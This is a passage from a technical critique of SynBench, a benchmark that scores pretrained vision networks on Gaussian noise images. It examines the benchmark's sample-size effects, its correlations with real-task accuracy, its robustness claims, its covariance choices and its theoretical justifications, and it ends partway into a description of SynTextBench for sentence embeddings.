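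The strangest result is ResNet-50's, which is the highest of the ten (0.66) when the threshold starts at 0.7 but zero when it starts at 0.85. Its fitted classifier must therefore have stayed below about 85% accuracy on practically every level, including those where 100% is possible. The 0.66 comes from unusually large scaled margins, which tend to grow when accuracy is poor, as the derivation of the reference curve showed. Given that the score falls to 0.33 when the threshold starts at 0.75, these margins must average at least 1.8, while the reference is close to 1 on most levels.

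The poor accuracy probably comes from the Gaussian fit. An ordinary linear probe reached 99.8% on Gaussian images, so the network is not the cause. A SimCLRv2 ResNet of this size outputs 4,096 numbers, twice the number of training examples, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. For such cases, Ko and colleagues prescribe keeping only the directions in which the data vary, but that does not supply the missing information.

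### How sample size affects the score

The ten published scores use 2,048 training examples per level, and almost all of them rise with more examples. ViT-B/16 scores 0.33 with 2,048 examples per level, 0.45 with 4,096, 0.52 with 8,192, 0.56 with 16,384 and 0.59 with 32,768. The network is the same throughout, so its low score at 2,048 must be partly due to the number of examples used in the test.

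A rough calculation suggests that nearly all of the rise is estimation error. Suppose that the representation consists of p numbers, follows two Gaussians exactly, and preserves a fixed fraction κ of the separation between the classes, so that δ = κs takes the place of s. With means and covariance estimated from n examples, a standard approximation gives Fisher's rule an accuracy of

Φ( δ²√(1 − r) / √(δ² + r) ), where r = p/n.

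The estimated centre margin is also too long by a factor of (δ² + r)/δ², which lowers the scaled margins. For ViT-B/16, which has p = 768, choosing κ = 0.39 to match the last score gives predictions of 0.34, 0.46 and 0.53 for the first three sample sizes, each within about 0.01 of the published value. With unlimited data, the score would be about 0.61.

The same calculation applies to the comparison between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, whose ranking can reverse with the choice of covariance. ViT-L/16 outputs 1,024 numbers, so its covariance matrix is harder to estimate than that of ViT-B/16. With κ again at 0.39, the predicted scores are 0.27 at 2,048 examples and 0.58 at 32,768, compared with the 0.26 and 0.58 that Ko and colleagues report. Both networks apparently preserve the same share of the signal, and ViT-L/16 has the lower published score because its representation is longer.

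This close fit is some evidence that the representations of Gaussian noise are nearly Gaussian, at least for these two networks. The same may not hold for photographs. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), which also builds a classifier on a Gaussian model of representations, first fine-tunes the encoder so that its representations form a Gaussian mixture. For ImageNet, it adds a further penalty on each class's distance from a Gaussian.

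Ko and colleagues present stability across sample sizes as an advantage of their method. SynBench ranks ViT-B/16 above ViT-B/16-in21k at all five sizes, whereas ranking them by the validation loss of a probe on the same images reverses the order at 4,096 examples. But this is only one pair of models, and SynBench's ranking of the two ResNets reverses between 2,048 examples (0.66 for ResNet-50, 0.60 for ResNet-101) and 8,192 (0.69 and 0.84).

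### Agreement with accuracy on real tasks

The main validation compares SynBench with average linear-probe accuracy on 27 real tasks, for the five networks with published results on all of them. Ko and colleagues computed several older measures on the same Gaussian images for comparison:

- validation loss, the probe's average loss on held-out images
- description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to somebody who already has the representations
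- LogME, which estimates how probable the labels are under a linear model of the representations
- SFDA, a measure based on Fisher's discriminant

For the first two, lower is better, so a correlation of −0.92 is as good as one of 0.92.

| Measure | Five networks, 2,048 examples | Five networks, 8,192 | Five networks, 32,768 | Nine networks, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBench | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
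| Validation loss | −0.55 | −0.81 | −0.92 | −0.58 |
| Description length | −0.50 | −0.68 | −0.91 | −0.67 |
| LogME | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| SFDA | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

SynBench does clearly better than the others when examples are few. At 32,768 examples, the validation loss predicts the five networks' real accuracy as well as SynBench does, which suggests that the margins add little information beyond the probe's performance. Some real datasets are worse predictors than both SynBench and the validation loss. Over the same five networks, the correlation with average accuracy is 0.64 for ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs), 0.57 for ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) and −0.03 for ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions).

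Removing ViT-B/32 lowers the 0.92 to 0.48. Recalculating from the published scores without that network also lowers SynBench's 0.79 to 0.37 and its 0.89 to 0.40. At 32,768 examples, the figure for validation loss weakens even more than SynBench's, from −0.92 to −0.18. Ko and colleagues did not make this check, and the recalculated figures are also unreliable because they are based on only four networks.

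The extension to nine networks added four EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks in increasing sizes. The overall correlation stayed high because the EfficientNets have both low scores and low real accuracy. Among the four EfficientNets, however, the correlation is −0.97. From the smallest to the largest, real accuracy rises (72.5%, 72.6%, 73.1%, 73.9%) while the score falls (0.19, 0.19, 0.17, 0.09). SynBench can apparently distinguish some families, but a user who relied on it to choose among the EfficientNets would pick the least accurate ones.

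The results for single tasks vary just as widely. The correlation is 0.91 for a set of aerial photographs and 0.90 for car models, but only 0.30 for ImageNet. It is negative for seven of the 27 tasks, including CIFAR-10 (−0.30) and CIFAR-100 (−0.50). Ko and colleagues reply that no score could follow every task, but this does not explain why a score based on brightness in static should correlate positively with accuracy on cars and negatively with accuracy on CIFAR-100. Chance is enough to explain the difference, since only five networks were compared.

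They also checked whether the correlation depends on how closely the tasks resemble the pretraining images. It stayed between 0.82 and 0.93 when they averaged only over tasks increasingly unlike ImageNet-21k, but fell to 0.56 for tasks with more than 100 classes. They describe this as better than the best older measure, at 0.19, but validation loss is a stronger predictor on the same tasks, with a correlation of −0.75.

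The same mistake affects their summary of all the tasks. They rank the five measures by correlation with each task and put SynBench first, with an average rank of 2.11, and validation loss last, with 3.68. These figures match a ranking of the raw coefficients, which puts validation loss last on a set of tissue slides even though its coefficient of −0.99 makes it an almost perfect predictor there. Reversing the sign for the two measures where lower is better changes the average ranks to about 2.6 for validation loss, 2.7 for description length and 2.8 for SynBench.

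### Whether the score measures robustness

Everything so far concerns ordinary accuracy. SynBench also claims to measure robustness, but it computes margins in the representation space, while an attacker alters the input image.

This makes no difference if the network is linear and invertible, z = Ax. Fisher's rule on the representations then has weights proportional to (AAᵀ)⁻¹Aμ, and applying them to z gives μᵀx, the optimal classifier on the original images. The matrix A cancels, so with an exact fit the network scores 1 at ε = 0 and every margin in the input space is unchanged.

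A nonlinear network can score almost as well with hardly any robustness. For example, a network could output the average brightness correctly but report the opposite class whenever some other weighted sum of the pixels falls into one of many thin bands. If the bands are 0.000001 wide and 0.01 apart, about one random image in 10,000 lands in a band, and the score barely changes. But an attacker can always reach a band by changing that sum by at most 0.005. Random samples cannot reveal this weakness, however many the tester draws.

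Real networks seem to have a similar weakness. In the PGD test, all ten probes ended between 49.6% and 55.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ViT-B/16-DINO, for example, fell from 99.3% to 50.4%. A robust solution exists, since the best classifier on the raw images has accuracy Φ(s − 0.2) under an attack of strength 0.2. It therefore loses at most eight percentage points at every difficulty level, if the attack strength is in the same units as the data.

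Across the ten networks, the SynBench score has a correlation of −0.11 with attacked accuracy and 0.86 with ordinary probe accuracy, where the rank correlation is 0.96. On its own synthetic task, SynBench therefore ranks networks by accuracy and gives no information about which of them resist an attack. The attacked accuracies all lie close to 50%, which is puzzling because an attack can drive a two-class classifier well below that. PGD may have caused the classifier to assign almost every image to the same class.

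Some evidence from photographs points in the other direction. Ko and colleagues attacked probes on CIFAR-10 with the CW attack and found a correlation with SynBench of 0.74 to 0.84, depending on the number of synthetic examples. They give these coefficients without the results for individual networks, so a reader can't tell whether one network dominates again.

The preprint lists AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for five ViTs, and these don't support the claim. AutoAttack succeeded on 80.1% of images for ViT-B/16, which scores 0.33, but on only 58.5% for ViT-B/32, which scores 0. The success rates for the other three were 53.2% for ViT-L/16, 92.1% for ViT-B/16-in21k and 98.9% for ViT-Ti/16. The correlation between the scores and the share of failed attacks is 0.13.

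### Choosing the attack strength for robust probing

Ko and colleagues propose choosing ε for robust linear probing by taking the value at which the SynBench-Score peaks. Robust linear probing trains a linear classifier on attacked pictures while the network stays frozen. It looks for the classifier weights that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation δ of the picture with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

For ViT-B/16, the score is 0.33 at ε = 0, rises to 0.37 at ε = 0.2 and falls to 0.07 at ε = 0.8. The table gives the percentage-point changes from ordinary probing to robust probing at the ε with the highest score. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

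| Network | ε at the peak | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | TinyImageNet accuracy | TinyImageNet robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +2.7 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.2 | +0.4 | +3.0 | −0.2 | +6.6 |
| ViT-B/16-in21k | 0.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0 or 0.1 | 0 or −3.1 | 0 or +1.4 | 0 or +0.3 | 0 or +1.1 |

Of the four strengths tested (0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), 0.2 gave the first three networks their best robust accuracy on both datasets, with one tie. ViT-Ti/16 is the exception. Its score is 0.01 at strengths 0 and 0.1 and zero at 0.2 and 0.3. But its robust accuracy rose most at 0.2 on CIFAR-10 (by 1.9 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by 5.9) and at 0.3 on TinyImageNet (by 2.2 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.9).

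The gains for the larger networks are real, but they are probably not due to the score. All three networks peak at 0.2, so always using 0.2 would have done as well.

The ε in the score also differs from the ε in robust probing, because the first limits a change to the representation and the second limits a change to the picture. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by 10 would move the score's peak from ε = 0.2 to ε = 2 without changing how well attacks on the picture work. Scores at a given ε above zero are therefore hard to compare between networks whose outputs have different scales.

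The peak may have little to do with attacks. If the representations were exactly Gaussian and the fit perfect, raising ε could only lower the accuracy. Scaled margins would grow, but not enough to compensate, so the score would always be highest at ε = 0. A peak anywhere else must come from estimation error or from representations that aren't Gaussian. Estimation error is the more likely cause, because a larger ε has the same effect on the weights as adding equal variance in every direction, a standard remedy for a badly estimated covariance matrix. If so, the peak would move towards zero with more examples per level.

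Earlier versions of the work judged robust probing by average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, with mixed results. In the preprint, ViT-B/16 gained 0.5 points and ViT-B/32 lost 0.1. In a workshop paper from the same year, Ko and colleagues reported gains of 1.0 and 0.8 points for the same two networks. These differences between versions are as large as most of the effects.

### Stated limits and outside evidence

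Ko and colleagues' method deals with linear probing, and they say they cannot fully justify a link with tasks other than classification. It handles two classes at a time, although a tester could break a larger problem into pairs. Synthetic data inevitably misses details of real tasks, and they call the score "an easy first check". Someone who has representative data for their own task should train a linear probe on it instead.

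They also suggest deciding when SynBench is inappropriate by testing whether the user's data could have come from the assumed Gaussian distribution. For CIFAR-10, a set of house-number photographs and TinyImageNet, the test gave p-values between 0.31 and 0.58 under identity covariance, so it didn't reject the Gaussian assumption for any of them. Photographs plainly don't look like Gaussian noise, so a test that can't distinguish the two can't reliably identify when SynBench is inappropriate.

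Ko and colleagues, who developed SynBench, did the validation described above themselves, but outsiders could easily repeat it because the released code scores a network with a single command. Recent work on related problems suggests what a stronger validation would involve. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) used 24 pretrained models to compare 12 synthetic face datasets with seven real benchmarks. The two best synthetic datasets agreed with the real benchmarks about as well as the real benchmarks agreed with one another. That level of agreement is a fairer standard than a correlation of 1, and it would suit SynBench, given how much its 27 tasks disagree. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025), which studies ways to predict a model's performance after fine-tuning, used pools of 11 and 10 models and a rank correlation that gives extra weight to the best models. SynBench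 would probably do poorly on such a measure, since ViT-L/16 has the highest real accuracy of the original five models but the second-lowest SynBench score.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) uses an artificial worst case to show how evaluation without real data can fail. It trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Anyone who selected models on synthetic data alone would miss the classifier's poor performance on real images.

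*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) examined measures computed from a network's weights, without input data. Replacing the weights of layers in a vision transformer with random ones produced networks that had the same metric values, though some had good accuracy and others near-random accuracy. SynBench runs images through the network, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but the same experiment would be a useful control. Ko and colleagues report no SynBench-Score for an untrained network, but such a network might score respectably, because a layer of random weights can still pass on an image's average brightness.

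## How the assumed covariance changes the ranking

The main version of SynBench uses noise images with independent pixels, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Ko and colleagues also tried a version with correlated pixels to explain why the original benchmark had ranked two networks in the wrong order.

### Two networks in the wrong order

With identity covariance, ViT-B/16 scores 0.33 and ViT-L/16 scores 0.26. But on three real datasets for which Ko and colleagues measured both accuracy and robustness, linear probes on ViT-L/16 are more accurate and more robust than those on ViT-B/16, often by a wide margin. SVHN is the set of house-number photographs, and robust accuracy is again accuracy under AutoAttack.

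| Dataset | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) | ViT-L/16 accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 robust accuracy (%) | ViT-L/16 robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 32.1 | 57.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 74.7 | 86.6 | 33.7 | 55.0 |
| SVHN | 65.4 | 68.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |

ViT-B/16's lead on the benchmark nearly disappears with 32,768 training examples per level. It also depends on ε, the budget of the classifier that SynBench fits to the representations. The two networks tie at ε = 0.5, and ViT-L/16 leads from 0.6 upwards. But even a tie would be a poor result, because the networks are 25 points apart in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

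### Correlating neighbouring pixels

The replacement for the identity matrix is a heptadiagonal covariance matrix. Each colour channel of a 224 by 224 image is a list of 50,176 numbers, so its covariance matrix has 50,176 rows and columns. The identity matrix is nonzero only on the main diagonal. The heptadiagonal matrix is also nonzero on the three diagonals above it and the three below, seven in all, so each number is correlated with the three before it and the three after it in the list. The red, green and blue channels remain independent of one another, and the class centres do not change.

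The assumed covariance captures only a small part of how pixels in a photograph depend on each other. If the list of pixel values runs through the image row by row, as is usual, each pixel is correlated with its neighbours to the left and right. It is independent of the pixel directly above, which is 224 places away in the list, and its three colour values are independent of each other. In photographs, all of these are usually correlated.

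The change makes the task harder but leaves the best classifier almost the same. Suppose that every number has variance 1 and that numbers one, two and three places apart have correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃. The variance of the average brightness is then larger by a factor of about

1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃),

which cannot exceed 4, because larger correlations would not form a valid covariance matrix. Apart from small effects at the ends of the list, every number has the same correlations with its neighbours, so Σ⁻¹μ still points along μ and the best classifier still compares average brightness with a threshold. With correlations of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, for example, the factor is 2.7, and the best accuracy at s = 2 falls from 97.7% to 88.8%. Ko and colleagues do not give the correlations they used, so nobody can reproduce their scores exactly from the paper.

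### The new scores for the two networks

| ε | ViT-B/16, identity | ViT-L/16, identity | ViT-B/16, heptadiagonal | ViT-L/16, heptadiagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The networks now tie at ε = 0, and ViT-L/16 leads at every larger ε. On this basis Ko and colleagues write that SynBench "now recommends ViT-L/16 over ViT-B/16". The recommendation depends entirely on the scores for ε above zero, which, unlike those at ε = 0, also depend on the scale of each network's outputs.

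The tie probably understates how well ViT-L/16 did, because estimation error lowers its score more than ViT-B/16's. If both networks had again preserved equal shares of the separation between the classes, and the extra noise had lowered ViT-B/16's score to 0.18, ViT-L/16's would have dropped to about 0.12, according to the approximation that reproduced the identity-covariance scores. To reach 0.18 as well, ViT-L/16 must have preserved roughly an eighth more than ViT-B/16. This estimate assumes 2,048 training examples per level, as in the main results. If that assumption is right, a run with 32,768 examples would put ViT-L/16 ahead at ε = 0 too.

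The heptadiagonal covariance does seem to reveal a real difference between the networks. It is much less clear whether that difference is related to their robustness on photographs, because the experiment corrects the order of only one pair. The other network in the comparison, ViT-Ti/16, comes last under either covariance and on all three datasets. ViT-B/32 would have been a harder test, because it scored zero under the identity covariance but resisted AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 far better than ViT-B/16 did. Ko and colleagues report no heptadiagonal score for it.

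### Changes among the other networks

The new covariance also reorders the networks that it was not meant to correct.

| Network | Identity, ε = 0 | Heptadiagonal, ε = 0 | Identity, ε = 0.1 | Heptadiagonal, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (SimCLRv2) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-101 (SimCLRv2) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| ViT-B/16-DINO | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/8-DINO | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
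| ViT-S/16-DINO | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| ViT-S/8-DINO | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B/16-in21k | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

At ε = 0, changing the assumed covariance moves ResNet-50 from first place to sixth and ViT-S/16-DINO from fifth to first. ViT-S/16-DINO rises mainly because its score hardly changes while the scores above it drop. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.65. At ε = 0.1 the correlation is 0.84, but the top network still changes, from ResNet-101 to ResNet-50.

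The largest change, ResNet-50's drop from 0.66 to 0.24, probably comes from its unreliable fit at ε = 0 rather than from the covariance of the images, since the network scores 0.53 under both covariances at ε = 0.1. ResNet-101, by contrast, loses 0.30 at ε = 0 and 0.27 at ε = 0.1.

One pattern does survive. All six networks pretrained without labels still score higher than all four pretrained with labels, at both values of ε.

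The heptadiagonal scores show little sign of predicting real accuracy better overall than the identity scores. Four of the networks have both a heptadiagonal score and a published average over the 27 real tasks. For these four, the correlation at ε = 0 is 0.46, compared with 0.37 for the identity scores at 2,048 examples, but four networks are too few for this difference to be meaningful.

### How far the synthetic images remain from real ones

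Ko and colleagues justify the heptadiagonal version by showing that it is closer to the real datasets. One of their measures is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through a standard image network, fits a Gaussian to each set of outputs, and computes

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two means and C₁ and C₂ the two covariances. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the centre of a Gaussian relative to the Gaussian's spread in each direction.

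| Dataset | FID, identity | FID, heptadiagonal | Mahalanobis, identity | Mahalanobis, heptadiagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 438 | 399 | 86,142 | 67,508 |
| SVHN | 406 | 370 | 71,527 | 57,604 |
| TinyImageNet | 403 | 361 | 76,706 | 59,979 |

The FID falls by only 9 or 10% and is still large. Ko and colleagues report an FID of 115 between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10, and 301 between ImageNet-21k and MNIST. By this measure, the improved noise is further from CIFAR-10 than ImageNet-21k's varied photographs are from MNIST's handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis distances fall by about a fifth, but they are harder to interpret because changing the covariance also changes the unit of measurement.

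If closeness to real data corrected the ranking, it is surprising that such a small step was enough. A more convincing experiment would vary the correlation strength in stages and check whether the ranking of many networks improves steadily as the FID falls.

### Whether the covariance was chosen after the fact

The 2024 paper suggests that Ko and colleagues found the mismatch before they introduced the heptadiagonal matrix. They begin with the real results for the two networks, note that SynBench suggests the opposite, calculate the distances "to uncover the reason behind the inconsistency", and then introduce the matrix as "an easy modification". Their 2022 preprint also suggests this order. In it, they used only the identity covariance and described the two networks as "generally on par" in the benchmark, but they already listed ViT-L/16 as more accurate on CIFAR-10 and harder to attack.

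The corrected order shows what a different covariance can do, but it is only weak evidence that this covariance is the right one. The paper does not say whether other matrices or correlations were tried, and it does not test the new covariance on a pair of networks that played no part in motivating it. None of this shows a search for a matrix that gave the desired answer. Correlating nearby pixels is an obvious first improvement, and someone who had never seen the mismatch might well have tried it.

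The problem is worse because several covariances are reasonable, and each could produce a different ranking. For face photographs, Ko and colleagues suggest a covariance in which each pixel is correlated with its mirror image on the other side of the face, or one with a block of correlated pixels in the centre. As written, the first makes the two halves of the image identical. Users could avoid an arbitrary choice by estimating the covariance from their own images, but if they have representative labelled images, they have little need for the benchmark.

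### What Gaussian mixtures capture in natural images

Apart from mathematical convenience, Ko and colleagues give two main reasons for using Gaussian data. The first is that Gaussian mixtures describe small pieces of natural images well. In *Natural Images, Gaussian Mixtures and Dead Leaves*, Zoran and Weiss (2012) fitted a mixture of 200 Gaussians to patches of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 pixels from photographs. The mixture assigned at least as high a probability to 1,000 new patches as any of the eight other models they tested, and it removed added noise better than all of them.

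The structure that the mixture learned depended on the number of components. A single Gaussian reproduced only the power spectrum of natural images, in which broad variations in brightness are much stronger than fine ones. Adding a second component greatly improved the fit. The two components had nearly the same patterns of variation but different overall strengths, so they separated high-contrast patches from low-contrast ones. The first eight to ten components described contrast. Later ones captured textures, and some of the rarer ones captured edges, with most of the variation on one side of a line across the patch.

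This is good evidence for a model rather unlike SynBench's. The components Zoran and Weiss found differ in their covariances, whereas SynBench's two classes share a covariance and differ only in their means. SynBench also models whole images of 50,176 pixels, while Zoran and Weiss's larger patches have 256. Before fitting, Zoran and Weiss subtracted the average brightness from every patch, which removed the one feature that separates SynBench's classes, so their results have no bearing on it.

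Their work does suggest a covariance that a tester could fix in advance, one that matches the power spectrum of photographs. It would correlate pixels over long distances in every direction, whereas the heptadiagonal matrix only correlates pixels up to three places apart. But much of the noise would then be variation in average brightness, so SynBench would need larger differences between the class means to keep the same range of difficulty.

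### When Gaussian data reproduce the errors of a linear model

The second reason is Gaussian universality, the finding that a linear model sometimes makes the same errors on complicated data as on Gaussian data. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) worked out when this holds for clustered inputs. In their set-up, a hidden linear rule with weights θ₀ labels each input x according to θ₀ᵀx, possibly with noise, and a linear model learns from n labelled inputs of d numbers each. They let n and d grow together with the ratio α = n/d fixed, and use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, to derive formulas for the training and test errors.

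The errors become simpler as the assumptions become stronger:

- If θ₀ is unrelated to the cluster centres, and the loss function and labelling rule are symmetrical, the positions of the centres do not affect the errors.
- If all clusters also share one covariance, the errors equal those on a single Gaussian with that covariance.
- If, in addition, the regularisation (the penalty on large weights) shrinks to zero and the best fit is unique, even the shape of the covariance stops mattering.

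For least squares with α > 1 and negligible regularisation, the training error is (α − 1)Δ/α, where Δ is the variance of the label noise. With twice as many examples as numbers per example (α = 2), it is half the noise variance. The training error does not depend on the covariances of the clusters, but the test error does.

Pesce and colleagues randomly transformed images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training errors followed the Gaussian predictions. But the labels came from a random rule unrelated to the images' content. Universality can fail when the clusters have very different covariances, and it also fails when θ₀ is even slightly correlated with the cluster centres.

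In SynBench the labels are as strongly correlated with the structure of the data as they can be, because each example's label is the cluster it belongs to and the best weights point from one cluster's centre to the other's. Ko and colleagues appeal to a result for overparameterised models, which have more weights than training examples, and say that it holds even when this correlation is strong. They argue that large pretrained networks are heavily overparameterised. But linear probing trains only the final classifier, which for ViT-B/16 has 768 weights, fewer than the 2,048 examples used to fit it.

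A more basic difficulty is that these theorems compare linear models trained on two kinds of input, whereas SynBench feeds Gaussian noise into a nonlinear network as pixels. The theorems could justify replacing the representations of photographs with Gaussian vectors that have the same mean and covariance. But a nonlinear network may respond differently to noise than to photographs with the same pixel covariance, so the theorems do not rule out the changes in ranking described above.

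### Later universality results and adversarial error

A mixture that gives each class its own Gaussian is easier to justify than a single Gaussian. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) showed that, for generalised linear models, such mixtures can reproduce high-dimensional learning results for several kinds of data, including images from a generative network.

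The covariance still has to be right. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025) proved that when a linear model is trained on synthetic data and tested on a different target distribution, a mismatch in covariance affects the test error but, surprisingly, a mismatch in means does not. The result concerns training data, so it does not carry over directly to a benchmark, but it is an independent reason to treat the identity covariance as a substantive assumption.

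Recent papers derive exact formulas for adversarial error under assumed data models. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) derives the first high-dimensional limits for attacks that fool a linear classifier without changing the true label. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* assumes Gaussian mixture data and proves that, except in the simplest case, adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. Neither paper shows that photographs behave like the assumed data.

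Universality plausibly extends to attacks on a linear classifier that acts directly on the input. An ℓ2 attack of size ε shifts wᵀx by at most ε‖w‖₂, so two datasets that lead to the same weights and the same distribution of wᵀx within each class also give the same robust accuracy. An attack on a pretrained network, however, exploits how the network responds to small changes around a particular image, and that response can be quite different for a photograph and for static.

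### The goodness-of-fit test

The test with which Ko and colleagues checked whether real images could have come from their Gaussians also relies on the Mahalanobis distance. If an image x comes from a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ, its squared Mahalanobis distance,

(x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m),

follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. Under identity covariance, the test gave 0.37 for CIFAR-10, 0.58 for SVHN and 0.31 for TinyImageNet. Under the heptadiagonal covariance it gave 0.65, 0.83 and 0.51. The test therefore did not reject the second Gaussian either.

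The test rejected neither distribution, even though the same images cannot have come from both, so a failure to reject does not show that the images are Gaussian. The rise in the p-value from 0.37 to 0.65 also does not show that the second distribution fits better, because a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true.

With identity covariance and the same mean for every pixel, the distance also depends only on the pixels' values, not their arrangement, so randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels leaves its p-value unchanged. Because only large distances count against the hypothesis, a blank image with every pixel equal to the mean gets a p-value of 1.

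The published values are puzzling. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and the squared distance should be close to that number, with a standard deviation of only about 549. An image whose squared distance is 2% too large or too small therefore gets a p-value of practically 0 or 1. Ko and colleagues do not explain how they reduced thousands of images to one p-value per dataset. A figure such as 0.37 could be an average of many zeros and ones, which would not be a valid p-value. The Mahalanobis distances in their other table do not fit the hypothesis either. If 86,142 is a squared distance, it is more than 100 standard deviations too small. If it is not squared, its square is in the billions, which is far too large.

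Measuring the correlation between horizontally adjacent pixels would settle the matter much more simply. Under identity covariance, this correlation should be within about 0.01 of zero over the roughly 50,000 pairs in one colour channel. Almost any photograph containing a recognisable object would fail this test. The heptadiagonal model allows for these correlations, but with pixels listed row by row, it would fail the same test on vertically adjacent pixels.

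## Synthetic sentences for testing language model embeddings

SynTextBench applies the idea behind SynBench to text. *On Robustness-Accuracy Characterization of Large Language Models using Synthetic Datasets* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to test sentence embeddings, the representations that language models compute from whole sentences. The benchmark generates artificial sentences labelled positive or negative and checks how well a linear classifier separates the positive embeddings from the negative ones.

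Ko and colleagues avoid real text mainly because of leakage. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the test sets later used to judge them. A freshly generated string of words is very unlikely to be in the training data. Ko and colleagues also decided against having a language model write the sentences, because the tester could not set the difficulty and the test might favour the model that wrote them.

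### Building a sentence

The words come from SentiWordNet 3.0, a lexicon that gives each sense of an English word a positivity score and a negativity score. A word goes on the positive list if its positivity score is higher, on the negative list if its negativity score is higher, and on the neutral list if both are zero. The lists have 23,147 positive, 26,440 negative and 154,993 neutral entries. A low score can be enough, so "able" counts as positive with a score of 0.125. Ko and colleagues drop the distinction between senses, so a word with several meanings can be on more than one list.

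Each sentence follows the pattern of nested brackets. A new word opens a bracket and a second copy of it closes the bracket, with the most recently opened bracket closing first. At every step the generator ends the sentence with a small probability, taken from the frequency of sentence endings in English Wikipedia. Otherwise it either repeats the last unpaired word or draws a new one, with equal probability. If there is no unpaired word, it draws a new one.

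In a positive sentence, each new word is neutral with probability p and positive with probability 1 − p. Negative sentences use negative words in place of positive ones. The benchmark has 20 tasks, from p = 0, the easiest, to p = 0.95, the hardest, in steps of 0.05.

Suppose the label is positive and p = 0.5. The generator might draw "radiant" from the positive list and "gravel" from the neutral list, repeat "gravel", draw "honest" from the positive list, repeat it, and finally repeat "radiant":

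*radiant gravel gravel honest honest radiant*

One published example of a positive sentence is "smarmily smarmily fairness covetously infuse soothing subtly subtly soothing", and one negative example consists only of "blindly blindly". Most English speakers would take "smarmily" and "covetously" as criticism, so a model that has learned how people use these words could score lower because of it.

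### The best accuracy on these sentences

The tester knows the best possible accuracy for Gaussian images, but Ko and colleagues do not give it for their sentences. They report only the accuracy of a simple algorithm that looks words up in SentiWordNet. This accuracy falls as p rises and is a lower bound on the best possible accuracy.

The optimum could be calculated, however, because the generator is fully specified. The bracket pattern is equally likely under either label, so only the newly drawn words w₁, …, wₘ matter. If f₊, f₋ and f₀ are the probabilities of drawing a word from the positive, negative and neutral lists, the best rule answers "positive" when

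Σ ln [ (p·f₀(wᵢ) + (1 − p)·f₊(wᵢ)) / (p·f₀(wᵢ) + (1 − p)·f₋(wᵢ)) ] > 0.

This ignores the tiny chance that a new draw matches the last unpaired word. If no word were on two lists, a single positive or negative word would determine the label, and the best accuracy on sentences with m drawn words would be 1 − pᵐ/2. For m = 8, that is 99.8% at p = 0.5, 78.5% at p = 0.9 and 66.8% at p = 0.95. Overlap between the lists lowers the actual figures.

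The rule does not depend on word order, so the nesting does not affect the right answer. The rule also provides no information about robustness. The best robust accuracy would depend on which edits an attacker may make, and SynTextBench does not specify any.

### From embeddings to a score

Ko and colleagues treat the embeddings of each class as a Gaussian cloud and whiten them, which means rescaling the cloud until its variance is 1 in every direction. If a class has covariance Σ = FSFᵀ, where the columns of F are the cloud's main directions and S holds the variances along them, the whitened version of an embedding z is

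ẑ = S^(−1/2) Fᵀ z.

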